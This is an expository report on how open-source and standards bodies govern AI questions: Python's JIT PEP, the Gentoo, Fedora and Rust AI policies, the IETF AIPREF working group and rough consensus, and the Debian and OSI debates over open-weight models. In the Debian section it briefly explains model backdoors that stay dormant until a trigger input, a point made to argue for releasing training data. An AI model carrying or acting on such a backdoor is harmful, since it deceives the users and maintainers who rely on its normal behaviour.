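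On 5 June 2026, the Python Steering Council asked for a Standards Track Python Enhancement Proposal (PEP) for the JIT project. *An announcement from the Steering Council regarding the JIT project* said the PEP should cover topics including long-term maintenance, compatibility with debuggers and other tools, and measurable targets with dates. New work on the JIT compiler had to stop in the main branch until the council accepted a PEP. If it didn't accept one within six months, the code would have to be removed. The council accepted part of the blame, admitting that it had not been strict enough about process for a change of this size.

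A developer on the project replied that this forced a choice between rushing the discussion and letting the work stall. He argued that full-time staff could continue on a separate copy, but volunteers would struggle to keep it up to date. Council members promised flexibility on the deadline but kept the freeze because they didn't want the compiler to change while people debated it.

Ostrowski, Jin and Bucher (2026) reported in *PEP 836* that the compiler made Python about 4–12% faster on average across the main platforms. They committed to reaching at least 20% in the version of Python that can run threads in parallel by the first beta release of Python 3.17. The council found some of the answers unconvincing in September, according to a Japanese account by technews (2026), *Pythonの実験JITが消えるまでに起きたこと*. Among other things, it wanted compatibility checks much earlier than 2028. Savannah Ostrowski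 withdrew the proposal on 19 October because the authors lacked the capacity to meet the council's standard. In November, PyCoder's Weekly *Issue #759* (2026) reported that the compiler would leave the main branch.

Ostrowski was on the council throughout but still had to follow its process. She had mentioned her work on the compiler when standing for election, and the conflict-of-interest rule would have kept her from voting on her own proposal.

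It isn't obvious why the compiler needed a PEP when AI tools did not, since both started informally and affect how maintainers spend their time. One difference is that the compiler creates obligations for people who never chose to work on it, such as the maintainers of debuggers and the Linux distributions that package Python, while a guideline for contributors mostly affects contributors. This explains why the council cares less about the tone of a page on AI, but this reasoning doesn't fit copyright well. If a court found that merged LLM code infringed someone's rights, every distributor of Python would have that code too.

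How easily a decision can be reversed matters more. Anyone can propose an edit to the guidelines, and a core developer can merge it within days. In the announcement, Wijaya expected the page to keep changing along with the tools. Removing a compiler is much harder once millions of users rely on it, which is a good reason to ask for commitments before adding one. Again, the argument applies better to the rule than to its effects, since deleting a paragraph from the guide wouldn't remove code merged while it was there.

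PEP 13's preference for informal agreement probably explains the rest. The core team could already deal with bad submissions, and its members were not deadlocked over the guidelines, so the council had no dispute to settle. The compiler shows the risk of that approach. Everyone left its status vague because the work was going well, and the demand for a decision came more than two years later, after people had built plans around it. Something similar could happen with AI-assisted code if a copyright claim arrived after several years of merging it.

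The Python Steering Council has begun to deal with AI directly. On 23 July it discussed adding an AGENTS.md file, which coding agents read for instructions, to the CPython repository. Levin's README patch had started a similar discussion in the kernel, which led to a written policy.

### Gentoo, Fedora and Rust

Small groups in other projects have formally decided the same question. Developers of Gentoo, a Linux distribution, elect a council of seven each year. After a proposal by the developer Michał Górny and a debate on the project's mailing list, the council voted on 14 April 2024 to forbid contributions made with the help of AI tools that process natural language. Six members voted in favour and one was absent. Górny's reasons were copyright, quality and the ethics of the AI industry. The ban covers Gentoo's own work but still allows upstream software written with AI, a distinction Geiger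 also made for Debian.

The council made its decision when coding tools were far less capable than they are now, and the quality argument has weakened faster than the other two. The motion has no end date, but a later council may revisit it if someone makes the case for a tool that avoids all three problems. Showing that the tool writes good code would therefore not be enough.

Fedora, a distribution that the software company Red Hat sponsors, has a council of elected and appointed members. In October 2025, the council set a stricter test for its AI policy, which needed full consensus according to the *Council Policy Proposal*. Members couldn't cast a neutral vote, and anyone voting against had to attend the next meeting and explain why. The discussion had run for almost four weeks, and for most of that time it was unclear which draft people were discussing. The Fedora Council (2025) agreed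 to the latest revision on 22 October.

Fedora's policy allows AI-assisted contributions but holds contributors accountable for them. Contributors must disclose a tool if they take a significant part of the work from it unchanged. This rule is firmer than Python's, though easier to avoid by editing the output. The policy also bars reviewers from letting an AI system make the final judgement on a contribution. It includes an obligation that Python's reviewers removed, even though requiring unanimity can produce vague texts because every member has to accept every clause.

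Rust, another programming language, leaves most decisions to specialised teams. Members approve a proposal one by one, and any of them can hold it up by registering a concern that the others must resolve. Rust's teams adopted a policy on LLM use instead of a stricter one proposed as RFC 3959. (Rust's RFCs are design proposals, closer to PEPs than to the IETF's documents or Wikipedia's discussions.) A single member can delay a permissive rule as easily as a ban, so the procedure favours texts that both camps can tolerate. Gentoo's council needed only a majority, so it could pass a rule that one camp would never have accepted.

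## Rough consensus in standards bodies: AI preferences at the IETF

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has no members, so it has no list of eligible voters for a ballot like Debian's. Since January 2025 one of its working groups has been trying to standardise how website owners tell AI developers whether they may use a site's content. The group missed its original deadline and then an extended one, largely because participants could not agree on what owners should be able to refuse. In October 2026 four large companies announced support for a simpler signal, which the group had not yet considered.

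### No members and no votes

Anyone can join a working group by subscribing to its mailing list. People take part as individuals, even if an employer pays for their time. The group develops its standard as an Internet-Draft, a working document that expires after six months unless someone updates it. When the chairs think a draft is ready, they issue a "last call" for remaining objections. They then send the draft to the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), made up mainly of the directors of the IETF's technical areas, which decides whether to publish it. Each published document gets an RFC ("Request for Comments") number.

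The chairs have to judge whether the group has reached "rough consensus". Resnick (2014) wrote *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* to explain the term because he thought many chairs had started counting heads. He began with the engineer Dave Clark's 1992 summary that the IETF rejects "kings, presidents and voting" and believes in "rough consensus and running code". Voting would also be impractical, since working groups recruit outside experts as they go along and have no defined membership.

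At meetings, chairs sometimes ask people to hum for or against an idea. This shows the chair roughly how much support the idea has without suggesting that the exact number matters. Resnick wanted chairs to use humming only to decide where to start the discussion. Some groups have tossed a coin to make that choice. If a group finds a fatal flaw in the winning proposal, it still has to fix the flaw or drop the proposal. Final decisions belong on the mailing list, where people who missed the meeting can object.

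### Why five people can outweigh a hundred

A group has rough consensus when it has properly considered every objection and either changed the draft or explained why it won't, even if the objector is not satisfied. Resnick advised chairs to ask whether anyone cannot live with a proposal, because asking whether everyone likes it brings out complaints about taste. The chair then asks for reasons, and the group works out which objections describe a real fault.

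Apparent agreement doesn't count as rough consensus when an objector gives up from exhaustion while the problem remains. It also doesn't count when two people stop objecting to each other's proposals so that both go into the standard, because the group is left with two unsolved problems.

In one of two extreme cases Resnick used to test the idea, a hundred participants support a protocol and five warn that it will congest the network because it has no way to slow down. If nobody replies to the five, the group has no consensus, however many people write in to say the draft is ready.

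In the second case, about half a dozen experts do the real work in a small group. One wants to replace a well-known algorithm with a more elegant one that runs especially well on that person's hardware. The others answer that the existing algorithm is widely used, works acceptably on that hardware, and carries less risk than a new one. The unhappy expert recruits a hundred people, mostly from the same company, who all write to the list in support. The chair asks each of them whether they have any new information, and none replies. Resnick argued that the chair may then declare rough consensus for the existing algorithm, with five people in favour and a hundred against, because the group has already answered the only objection.

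Resnick's reading was stricter than the IETF's earlier guidelines. The 1994 guidelines described rough consensus as the group's "dominant view", and a later version added that 51% was too little and 99% more than enough. Resnick thought a head count might help a chair guess the outcome but could not establish it. Wikipedia's closers are somewhere between the two positions, since they weigh arguments but treat 30% and 70% as rough boundaries.

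Resnick's text went through public review, and the IESG approved it as a statement of the community's consensus, but only as an informational document. It doesn't change any procedure, and Resnick admitted that many current practices did not match it.

His method depends heavily on the chair. A Wikipedia closer should be uninvolved and normally arrives when the discussion is over, while an IETF chair runs the group for months or years and then judges whether it has dealt with the objections. The method also works best when engineers can settle the matter by testing. They can test whether a protocol congests a network, but not whether a newspaper should be able to keep its articles out of a chatbot's answers.

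### Appeals

A participant who thinks the chairs misjudged the consensus first raises this with them, then with the area director who oversees the group, then with the IESG as a whole. A statement by the IESG (2025) clarifies how to approach each. The last step is an appeal to the Internet Architecture Board (IAB), a separate committee that looks after the internet's overall technical design. The IAB (2026) requires anyone appealing to it to identify the IESG decision, the grounds for challenging it and the remedy they want.

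An IETF appeal can go further than a review of a Wikipedia closure, which mostly concerns whether the closer summarised the discussion fairly. Resnick considered a technical error always a valid ground for appeal, so those hearing one can find that the group failed to take a problem into account. He expected the case of the hundred recruits to be extremely hard for them to resolve.

### What the AI Preferences group set out to do

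The IETF approved the charter of the AI Preferences working group, known as AIPREF, on 7 January 2025. Under the charter, in IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)*, the group has to produce three things:

- a vocabulary for stating preferences about the use of content in AI;
- a way to attach those preferences to content, for example in a website's robots.txt file;
- a method for reconciling preferences that conflict.

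A robots.txt file is a text file in which a site's owner lists which crawlers should stay out of which pages. The AIPREF vocabulary concerns how content is used after a crawler collects it, since a publisher may want a search engine to collect a page but not want anyone to train a model on it.

The charter also rules out several subjects, including technical enforcement of preferences, ways to verify a crawler's identity, and audits of AI training. The group can therefore define what "no AI training" means but can't design a way to find out whether a company complied.

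Mark Nottingham and Suresh Krishnan chair the group, and Paul Keller and Martin Thomson edit the vocabulary. Keller works for Open Future, which campaigns on open internet policy and whose proposal became the first draft. Thomson works for Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser.

### A year of moving deadlines

The charter gave the group until 31 August 2025 to send its documents to the IESG. The minutes of a July meeting, IETF's *AI Preferences*, show that the group still aimed to submit them in August and wanted something good enough to ship quickly. A design team had just spent two days working on the drafts in London. According to Open Future's August 2025 update, the chairs saw a reasonable level of consensus there, but two issues remained open. The main argument that summer was over a broad category for AI use (Open Future, *IETF AI Preferences vocabulary*, 2025).

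On 23 September the area director postponed the deadline by a year. At a meeting in Zürich in October, participants discussed replacing categories based on an AI system's inputs with categories based on its outputs. That seemed promising at the time, but according to the IETF (2026) minutes, Nottingham reported by March 2026 that people had criticised the resulting "ai-output" category.

Sometime before that March meeting, the group had also tried a last call and failed to reach consensus, according to the IETF's *Session Summary* (2026). The summary carries a warning that an AI tool generated it, and it gets the meeting number wrong. The minutes fit its account, because the chairs had by then removed many of the contentious terms and wanted to finish a minimal version. Nottingham complained that the group made progress at its special meetings but very little between them.

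### Training, search and everything else

By 2026 the argument had settled into three categories. The last column of the table gives the position Cooper (2026) described in early November in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*. Alissa Cooper, a former chair of the IETF, now runs the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre on technology policy.

| Category | What a website could allow or refuse | Main disagreement | Position in November 2026 |
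|---|---|---|---|
| AI training | Using its content to produce or refine a model | Whether to include simple tools such as spam filters | Close to agreement, with some wording open |
| Search | Indexing and ranking its content and showing links and excerpts | How far a search engine may change an excerpt or train models for search | Mostly agreed, provisionally |
| AI use | Feeding its content to a finished model, for example to answer a user's question | What the category should cover, and whether to have one | Still disputed |

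The most detailed record of the debate is the IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026), which cover three days in Toronto. The minutes list speakers' names without their employers, in keeping with the rule that everyone speaks as an individual, so readers often have to infer whose interests a speaker had in mind.

On training, participants first dropped the word "large" from the description of the models because nobody could set a sensible size threshold. They then argued about models that only classify things, such as spam filters and systems that detect child abuse images. Bradley Silver and Andrew Sullivan worried that a broad definition would cover harmless tools like these. A small group including both of them met over lunch and drafted text that excluded simple classifiers.

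The next day, participants compared a definition limited to generative models with one that covered AI models in general. A participant who goes by Timid Robot warned that the limited definition would allow a bait-and-switch, in which a developer trains a model for another purpose and later uses it to generate content. A poll showed a strong preference for the broad version. By the third day, the draft defined AI training as "using an asset in the production or refinement of an AI model", where an asset is any piece of content.

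The bait-and-switch argument answers Silver and Sullivan, but their worry still has some force because a site that refuses AI training in this sense also refuses to help improve spam filters. Under Resnick's test, the group may accept that drawback if it has considered it. The group also used its polls roughly as he recommended, to choose which text to work from. The minutes describe the resulting decisions as preliminary and subject to the mailing list, and the editors were to flag the new definitions as lacking final consensus.

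The search category exists because publishers fear losing their place in search results. In March, Nottingham mentioned a concern that sites opting out of AI training would also drop out of search, which some participants saw as an imbalance of power. The chairs had also learned that essentially all search now uses AI internally, so a simple line between "search" and "AI" no longer works.

In Toronto, participants wanted a definition that allowed links and excerpts but excluded AI-written summaries. One participant feared that banning anything "generative" would also ban automatic image cropping or matching a search to words with similar meanings. Henk Birkholz had the opposite worry, that a search company could train general models on publishers' content and call it search, and wanted any permitted training restricted to the search service itself. The room voted 75% to 25% to remove the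 requirement that excerpts be "verbatim", a change that would allow translation and text-to-speech. Two people replied that the group would then have to define which changes preserve a text's substance.

Publishers' main concern was the third category. When a chatbot answers a question by looking up web pages, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation, the reader may never visit those pages. Two participants cited data showing that this kind of crawling was replacing ordinary search traffic and hurting small publishers. They also complained of answers that damage a publisher's reputation, such as "Frankenstein recipes" and wrong travel itineraries. Another participant thought that trying to control how people use published information went against the basic bargain of the open web.

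Even people who wanted the category found it hard to define. When a user pastes a link into a chatbot, it is unclear whether the site's preference should apply to that request as it does to a crawler. The group agreed that the preference on training should also apply when a system learns from its users' conversations.

Participants also disagreed about exceptions. One, recorded as Lila, wanted the vocabulary to list legitimate reasons for disregarding a preference, such as academic research and accessibility, because cautious libraries and universities might otherwise treat every preference as a prohibition. Another, Glenn, strongly opposed turning such a list into formal exclusions and argued that the group's charter did not cover setting policy on internet access. Outside the group, *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF* (Noble, 2026) defended automated access to public web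 pages on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights organisation, because journalists, researchers and watchdogs depend on it.

The extended deadline passed in August 2026, and the group met in person at the end of that month. In September, Keller and Thomson (2026) published the eighth revision of their draft, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*. Cooper said the August meeting had produced new text on both training and search.

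### Four companies choose their own signal

On 30 October 2026, Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, submitted a ten-page draft of his own. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the same day that they would honour it, and Kelley told the group's mailing list that Anthropic had started implementing it.

Kelley's *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal* uses the existing robots.txt format. Sites normally address rules to a particular crawler by name, but under Kelley's proposal they would address them to a purpose, AI training, and every participating company would apply them. *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026) reproduces an example in which a site refuses training on everything except its press kit. A few lines like these would replace the growing list of crawlers that site owners have had to keep updating. The group's own draft on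 attaching preferences contains a similar mechanism, but Cooper noted that many existing crawlers could read Kelley's more quickly.

The proposal is an individual draft, which anyone can submit, and it has no official status. The IETF receives more than 1,000 such drafts each year. The group may adopt the proposal, merge parts of it into its own draft or decline to use it. Cooper expected the lack of official status to matter little if site owners started using the signal, because support from the largest search and AI companies could make it the standard in practice.

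The companies' descriptions of the signal already differ. Kelley's draft relies on the group's broad definition of AI training. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* refers to "foundational generative AI training", which sounds narrower and might not cover a classifier. According to Rijo, Google will apply the signal beyond training and also keep the site's content out of Gemini answers that cite web pages. A website could therefore write one line and get a different result from each company, the kind of problem a common vocabulary should prevent.

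Microsoft gave a start date of 1 February 2027, Google early 2027 and OpenAI "the coming months", while Anthropic gave no date. Microsoft will also retire an older opt-out method, so sites that rely on it will lose their opt-out on 1 March unless they switch.

Cooper mainly criticized the lack of an equivalent signal for search. Google and Microsoft, which run almost the entire web search market, could have let sites allow search and refuse training in the same simple way. The signal also doesn't settle the question of AI use, which publishers had argued for most urgently.

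Rough consensus is only partly to blame for this outcome. The group had spent almost two years answering objections, while the companies needed only to agree with one another. But the companies took the definition of training from the group's work, and their agreement went about as far as the group's had. A majority vote might have produced a category for AI use sooner, but it would not have given the companies any reason to respect it.

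In late November, after participants had increasingly raised questions about competition law, Nottingham (2026) announced for both chairs in *Handling antitrust / competition law concerns* that the group was not the place to debate them. Participants may state briefly that antitrust rules prevent them from joining a discussion, and anyone with a legal concern should contact the IETF's lawyers. The chairs will treat sustained antitrust arguments as disruptive and moderate them.

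An IETF working group has to answer only the objections that fall within its charter. This limit is sensible, since engineers can't decide whether a company has broken competition law. As a result, a publisher who believes the real problem is the market power of search companies can get an answer about the wording of "search" but not about market power.

### In what sense a voluntary standard binds

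The IETF has no power over crawlers. OpenAI calls its support for the new signal voluntary, and a company that ignores an AIPREF preference will not break any IETF rule. In Toronto the group considered text saying the vocabulary is meant to ensure that recipients understand a preference, not to require them to follow it. The text also notes that a robots.txt file carries no built-in proof of who wrote it.

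Rules made outside the IETF can make the standard binding. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lets companies voluntarily show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Most of the largest American and European model developers have signed it, according to Cooper, which commits them to respect machine-readable preferences. Work on that code helped prompt the IETF to set up the group. EU copyright law also lets rights holders reserve their online works from commercial text and data mining by machine-readable means. Neither the code nor the law requires the AIPREF vocabulary by name, but a published standard would make it harder for a company to claim that it had not understood a site's wishes.

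The group has been wary of contracts, another possible route. In Toronto a participant proposed stating that a website's terms of use legally prevail over its AI preferences. Others objected that terms a site imposes by itself differ from a negotiated agreement, and that the law varies between countries. Glenn argued that the IETF has no mandate to rank legal documents. Krishnan and a participant recorded as Paul defended the draft's original wording, "without prejudice to applicable laws", as neutral and leaving the legal position unchanged.

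The group's decision would become binding in stages. A settled definition limits what the editors can publish, and publication gives companies and lawmakers a text to refer to. A company is bound only if it promises to follow that text or a law requires it to.

### Paying members: the World Wide Web Consortium

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops standards for web pages and browsers, is a membership organisation of companies, universities and other bodies that pay annual fees based on their size and location. Each member appoints a representative to an Advisory Committee, which reviews proposed working groups and finished standards before the W3C approves them. W3C working groups also look for consensus and vote only as a last resort. When members do vote, each organisation has one vote, regardless of its size.

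A participant who can't accept a decision may file a formal objection with reasons. If nobody can resolve it, a council rules on it. The council consists of the W3C's chief executive and the members of two boards. The member organisations elect most of the board members.

The hundred recruits would not help a company in a formal count at the W3C, where a company has one vote however many of its employees are on a mailing list. The IETF relies on the chair to recognize that kind of recruiting. However, a small publisher can object at the IETF by sending an email, whereas it would have to pay a fee to vote at the W3C.

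The IETF and W3C mostly work on different parts of the problem. Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, found less direct duplication in their AI work than one might expect. Under its charter, AIPREF is to consult the W3C or WHATWG, which maintains the HTML standard, about placing preferences inside web pages.

### AI-written drafts and emails

The IETF had no general rule on AI-written contributions when the subject came up on its main discussion list in February 2026. Nick Hilliard reported that a couple of working groups had been receiving "AI slop emails", which he described as strangely ill-considered and apparently pasted from an LLM. He asked whether the IETF had guidelines on using LLMs constructively, and someone replied that it did not. Another participant compared the emails to student assignments that the teacher is the first person to read, and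 asked the steering group for guidance.

Bob Hinden suggested that authors disclose AI use in Internet-Drafts, though probably not in emails, and several people agreed. John Levine objected that the authors whose drafts suffer most from LLM writing would lie about it, either because their English was too poor to understand the rule or because they had a reason to hide it. Kernel developers had made much the same argument about their tag.

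In August, Farrell and Feng's *LLM Email Discussions* (2026) addressed the use of AI in emails. The draft grew out of an exchange in which one person used AI to express their own ideas, and a reader recognised the style and stopped engaging. Farrell and Feng thought neither person was wrong and that the community lacked shared norms. Like Kelley's proposal, theirs is an individual draft with no formal standing, and it will expire on 7 February 2027 unless they update it.

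AI-written messages are a particular problem for rough consensus because a group must answer every substantive objection, even if the person who raised it then disappears. LLMs make such objections easy to write, but volunteers still have to answer them. They also weaken Resnick's defence against recruited supporters. The chair in his example could dismiss the hundred newcomers because they had nothing to say when asked for their reasons. With an LLM, each of them could reply with a plausible technical paragraph within minutes, and the chair would have to read them all to find out whether any contained a new point.

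## Whether a model released without its training data counts as open source

The IETF's AI Preferences group has argued about the material used to train AI models, while Debian and the Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that approves open source licences, have argued about the trained models. Many developers release a model's weights (its trained parameters) under a free licence but withhold the training data. Debian's developers began the formal process for a vote on such models in April 2025, but the proposer called it off 17 days later. The OSI's board had adopted a definition of open source AI six months earlier, and some of the definition's critics then stood for election to the board.

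### Why models strain definitions written for software

A compiler translates the source code a programmer writes into a program that a computer can run. People can run the program without its source code, but they struggle to change it. The OSI's Open Source Definition, which grew out of Debian's guidelines, therefore requires source code in "the preferred form in which a programmer would modify the program".

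In *why you cannot apt install an llm yet*, slides for a talk, the Debian developer Andrea Pappacoda (2025) compares training data to source code, a neural network to the compiler, and the finished model to the program. The parallel is imperfect because weights are much easier to change than a compiled program. Anyone who has them can fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on new examples. But without the data and the training code, nobody can rebuild the model or check what went into it.

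### The argument that weights are enough

People who would accept a model with free weights and nothing else can argue as follows:

1. A free licence should let people use, study, change and share a work.
2. Source code matters because it is the form people prefer for making changes.
3. People who want to change a model, including its own developers, usually start from the weights.
4. A free licence on the weights therefore gives people what source code gives them for a program.

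In April 2025, readers of the Linux news site LWN.net argued over whether a model released without its training data counts as open source. One reader, mb (2025), in *Debian debates AI models and the DFSG*, compared calling such a model open source to telling people to use a closed-source program because they only want to run it. Another reader, kleptog, replied that a compiled program is good only for running, while the weights contain everything there is about the model.

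Kleptog had identified a real difference, since people routinely fine-tune models but seldom edit compiled programs. But fine-tuning is less suited to some changes, such as removing every trace of a private record. A developer would rather delete the record from the training data and train again. For that kind of change, a developer who withholds the data has a better form to modify than people who have only the released model.

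Mo Zhou, who proposed the Debian resolution, raised the security problem of backdoors. An attacker can train a model to behave normally until it receives a particular input. In *withdrawing Proposal A*, Zhou (2025) described a plan to plant a backdoor in a toy model using only a Raspberry Pi (a small, cheap computer) and ask how anyone would repair it by editing matrices of numbers. Having the training data would not guarantee that anyone found a backdoor, because a few bad documents are easy to miss among millions, but anyone who found those documents could remove them and retrain the model.

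One university or company could retrain a large model and share the result with everyone, and small models cost little to train. This weakens an argument that supporters of the weights-only view can make, that hardly anyone could afford to retrain a large model.

### The argument that the data is necessary

The opposing argument starts from how developers make a model:

1. The source of a work is what its makers need to produce it.
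2. Developers produce a model by running training code on data.
3. A model without its code and data therefore comes without its source, and fails any definition that requires source.

The Open Source Initiative rejects the comparison between training data and source code. Its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* contrasts the Linux kernel, which people write and can rebuild reliably, with language models, which develop abilities that even their creators can't reliably reproduce. This is a good objection to requiring that a model be exactly reproducible, but it is weaker against someone who only wants to train a similar model with some of the data changed, because that person still needs the data.

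The OSI's legal objection to requiring training data is stronger. A hospital may be allowed to train a model on patients' records but not to publish them. What counts as public domain also varies by country, so a developer who can lawfully use a text may be unable to promise that someone abroad can. A supporter of the requirement can accept all this and conclude that some models can't be free, just as Debian can't treat a program as free if its author has no right to release the source.

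The OSI and Debian's volunteers want a definition for different purposes. The OSI feared that requiring developers to release all training data would limit open source AI to a small number of models trained only on open data. Debian's volunteers have to maintain what they ship for years, possibly after its original developers have lost interest, so they have more reason to ask whether they could rebuild it themselves.

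### Debian's unfinished resolution

In February 2025, Zhou circulated a draft that included both the strict option and its opposite, which was titled "'Toxic Candy' is free software". "Toxic Candy" was a nickname for models released under a free licence without their training data. A reader on the Debian mailing list warned that adopting this second option would mean taking sides against authors who were suing AI companies over training. The formal discussion opened on 21 April with only the strict option.

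That option would have kept models released under a free licence "without original training data or program" out of "main", the section of the archive that makes up Debian proper. Zhou left open whether they could go in "non-free", a separate section for software that Debian may distribute but doesn't consider free. The text also did not specify what licence the training data needed.

According to Debian's published lists, three of the proposal's eight seconders, Christian Kastner, Timo Röhling and Matthias Urlichs, later seconded Marc Haber's permissive text on AI contributions in 2026. A developer could, without contradiction, be strict about what Debian ships but relaxed about the tools people use to make it.

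Thorsten Glaser answered three days after the discussion opened with a stricter text. Glaser (2025), in *[RFC] Counter-Proposal*, set these rules:

- For non-free, developers must have trained the model only on works they obtained legally, and must have followed those works' licences.
- For contrib, the model must meet the same standard as in main, though running it may require something from outside main, such as a driver for particular hardware.
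- For main, all the training works must be available under free licences, and all the training software must be in main. Debian must either train the model while building the package or be able to retrain it separately with effectively the same result.
- Anything people produce with a model can be no freer than the model itself, so code written with the help of a non-free model could not enter main.

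Glaser argued that a model's output is a derivative of its training data because the model is a lossy compression of that data. In support, Glaser cited research that extracted recognisable training text from ChatGPT. The research shows that models store some passages, but not that everything they generate derives from particular works.

Thomas Goirand offered on the Debian mailing list to second Glaser's counter-proposal, which he found much clearer than Zhou's. Simon Josefsson was willing to second a draft that would have given four extra years only to models already packaged before 2020, but he asked for a later cut-off, and Glaser agreed. The third version, *[RFCv3] Counter-Proposal* (2025), which came next, would have delayed enforcement until after Debian's next release and given four more years to any model already in the previous release. The counter-proposal never became an official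 option.

Time ran short partly because of Debian's own rules. Andrey Rakhmatullin asked on the Debian mailing list whether Zhou had called for the vote too early, since the project had seemed, after a 2021 vote, not to want months-long discussions. Zhou replied that Proposal A was mature and only the possible alternatives were not. A short discussion period works well if people have already drafted the rival texts, but in this case most of them had not.

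Zhou withdrew the proposal on 8 May, on the condition that it would stand if a rival proposal gathered enough support at the last minute. Zhou cited the lack of alternatives and said developers couldn't judge the proposal without knowing which packages it would affect, which nobody had checked. Zhou sketched a program that would go through every file in the archive and flag anything that might be a model, including any JSON or XML file with more than 1,000 numbers in it, for a person to examine. Zhou thought the missing work might take a couple of months.

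Glaser resubmitted the counter-proposal in February 2026, during the debate on AI contributions. By then its rule on generated code had much larger consequences. A developer called Ansgar replied on the Debian mailing list that the rule would ban the Linux kernel, the Python interpreter, the widely used LLVM compiler tools and everything that depends on them. Ansgar asked whether the alternative was to shut Debian down. Glaser had asked for help developing the text, saying he had little time for it.

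The August 2026 vote didn't settle the matter either, because it concerned contributions to Debian. Even Matthias Geiger's proposed ban explicitly excluded AI-related software.

### What the archive does without a rule

Delegates of the Project Leader check the licensing of new packages before admitting them to the archive. Without a resolution on models, both they and the developers who prepare the packages have to apply the general source code requirement case by case. The delegates can refuse a model that comes without its data, but another developer could reasonably argue that the weights are the source. Someone who wants to package a model can't know in advance which view will prevail.

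Older packages can be hard to judge. GNU Backgammon, which Debian has packaged for many years, contains a small neural network. In Pappacoda's slides, the package's former maintainer Russ Allbery admits to not having thought much about the weights, because it predates the "LLM craze". Stefano Zacchiroli reported on the Debian mailing list that the training program was apparently available under a free licence, and that the training data was apparently available too, but with no declared licence. Zacchiroli thought the data was probably not subject to copyright. The network might well have passed under Zhou's proposal, which required the data but did not mention its licence. The outcome under Glaser's proposal would have depended on whether Zacchiroli was right about copyright.

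In November 2025 Debian still had no LLM that users could install with its usual command, as the title of Pappacoda's talk indicates. The lack of a decision therefore affected new language models much as Zhou's rule would have, while older packages with small models stayed where they were. This is a cautious way to handle the uncertainty, since removing a package that people rely on is harder than not admitting it. But the developers who opposed Zhou's rule never got to vote against it.

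### How the OSI wrote its definition

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) began work on a definition of open source AI in 2022. *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* describes the process as co-design. After five workshops, participants adopted the four freedoms of free software: to use, study, modify and share. Four working groups then analysed four AI systems and voted on which components people would need to exercise those freedoms. Participants joined in a personal capacity, though many worked for organisations such as Google, Meta, Mozilla and the Wikimedia Foundation.

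The OSI sorted the components by comparing each one's votes with the average per component. It classed components with more than twice the average as required, and those with 1.5 to 2 times the average as likely required. It classed those with between half the average and the average as likely not required, and those with less than half as not required.

This method measures how popular each component is relative to the others. If every participant had voted for every component, each would have received exactly the average number of votes and none would have counted as required. Fewer than half of the components can get more than twice the average. The volunteers favoured the code for training and for processing data over access to the data itself. Their votes show which components they thought mattered most, but not whether they would have been content to do without the rest.

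In June 2024 the Open Source Initiative (OSI) board told its staff to produce a definition by its October meeting in Raleigh, North Carolina. The definition had to be "rooted in current practice" and have the support of people who deploy, use or are affected by AI. It also had to include positive examples of AI systems, so a definition that no existing system could meet would have failed. Josh Berkus and Aeva Black opposed the motion and Pamela Chestek abstained (Open Source Initiative, 2024). For the final version, the OSI also wanted endorsements from at least five people in each of six groups, including regulators, licence authors and people affected by AI decisions.

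Nine directors adopted the definition on 27 October 2024, in a meeting that lasted about an hour. The minutes, Open Source Initiative (2024), record that Carlo Piana proposed the resolution, Tracy Hinds seconded it and all the others approved. Of the two directors who had opposed the June motion, Berkus was absent and Black was no longer listed as a director.

### What the definition requires

An open source AI system must come with its parameters, the complete code used to train and run it, and what the OSI calls "data information". This information must be detailed enough that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". Developers must describe all the training data, including any they can't share, and list where to get the data that is publicly available or for sale.

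The OSI's FAQ goes a little further than the definition. It requires developers to share data that is free to redistribute, while the definition calls for a list of public data and where to find it. The difference matters if a website hosting the data later disappears.

The proposals in the two organisations differ mainly in what a developer must release along with the weights:

| Position | Training code | Training data |
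|---|---|---|
| Weights are enough | Not required | Not required |
| OSI definition | Required | A full description, and where to get the data that others can obtain |
| Zhou's proposal for Debian | Required | Required, with no licence specified |
| Glaser's proposal, for Debian's main section | Required, using only software in main | Required under free licences, with retraining that gives effectively the same model |

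Volunteers tested the definition on existing models. Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and Google's T5 passed. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because they lacked required components or had unsuitable legal terms. The OSI doesn't certify individual systems, so these results have no formal standing. But they show that the definition excludes several well-known open-weight models, even though critics considered it too lenient.

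One of those critics was Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software projects. Days after the definition came out, Kuhn wrote in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"* (2024) that it was what software freedom advocates had feared for decades. According to the free software news site FOSS Force, Bruce Perens, who wrote the original Open Source Definition, thought it would have been better to simply apply his text to AI.

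### The 2025 board election

Since 2013, the OSI's individual members and affiliated organisations have voted on some of its board seats. The votes are advisory, and the board makes the appointments, though it has generally followed the results.

Three seats on the OSI board were open in 2025. Kuhn ran for one of the affiliates' seats on a joint reform platform with Richard Fontana, a lawyer at Red Hat. A dispute had already begun over the OSI's decision to leave another hopeful, Luke Faraone, off the list of candidates. FOSS Force's *OSI's Roster of Board Election Candidates Doesn't Include Faraone* called the omission a "major election irregularity".

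Voting closed on the morning of 17 March. In *I Signed an OSI Board Agreement in Anticipation of Election Results*, Kuhn (2025) writes that the OSI emailed the candidates an hour later and gave them 47 hours to sign its board agreement, which governs directors' conduct. It demanded that they sign before it announced the results. Kuhn objected that the OSI had told candidates at a compulsory orientation session that they would not need to sign until the board appointed them.

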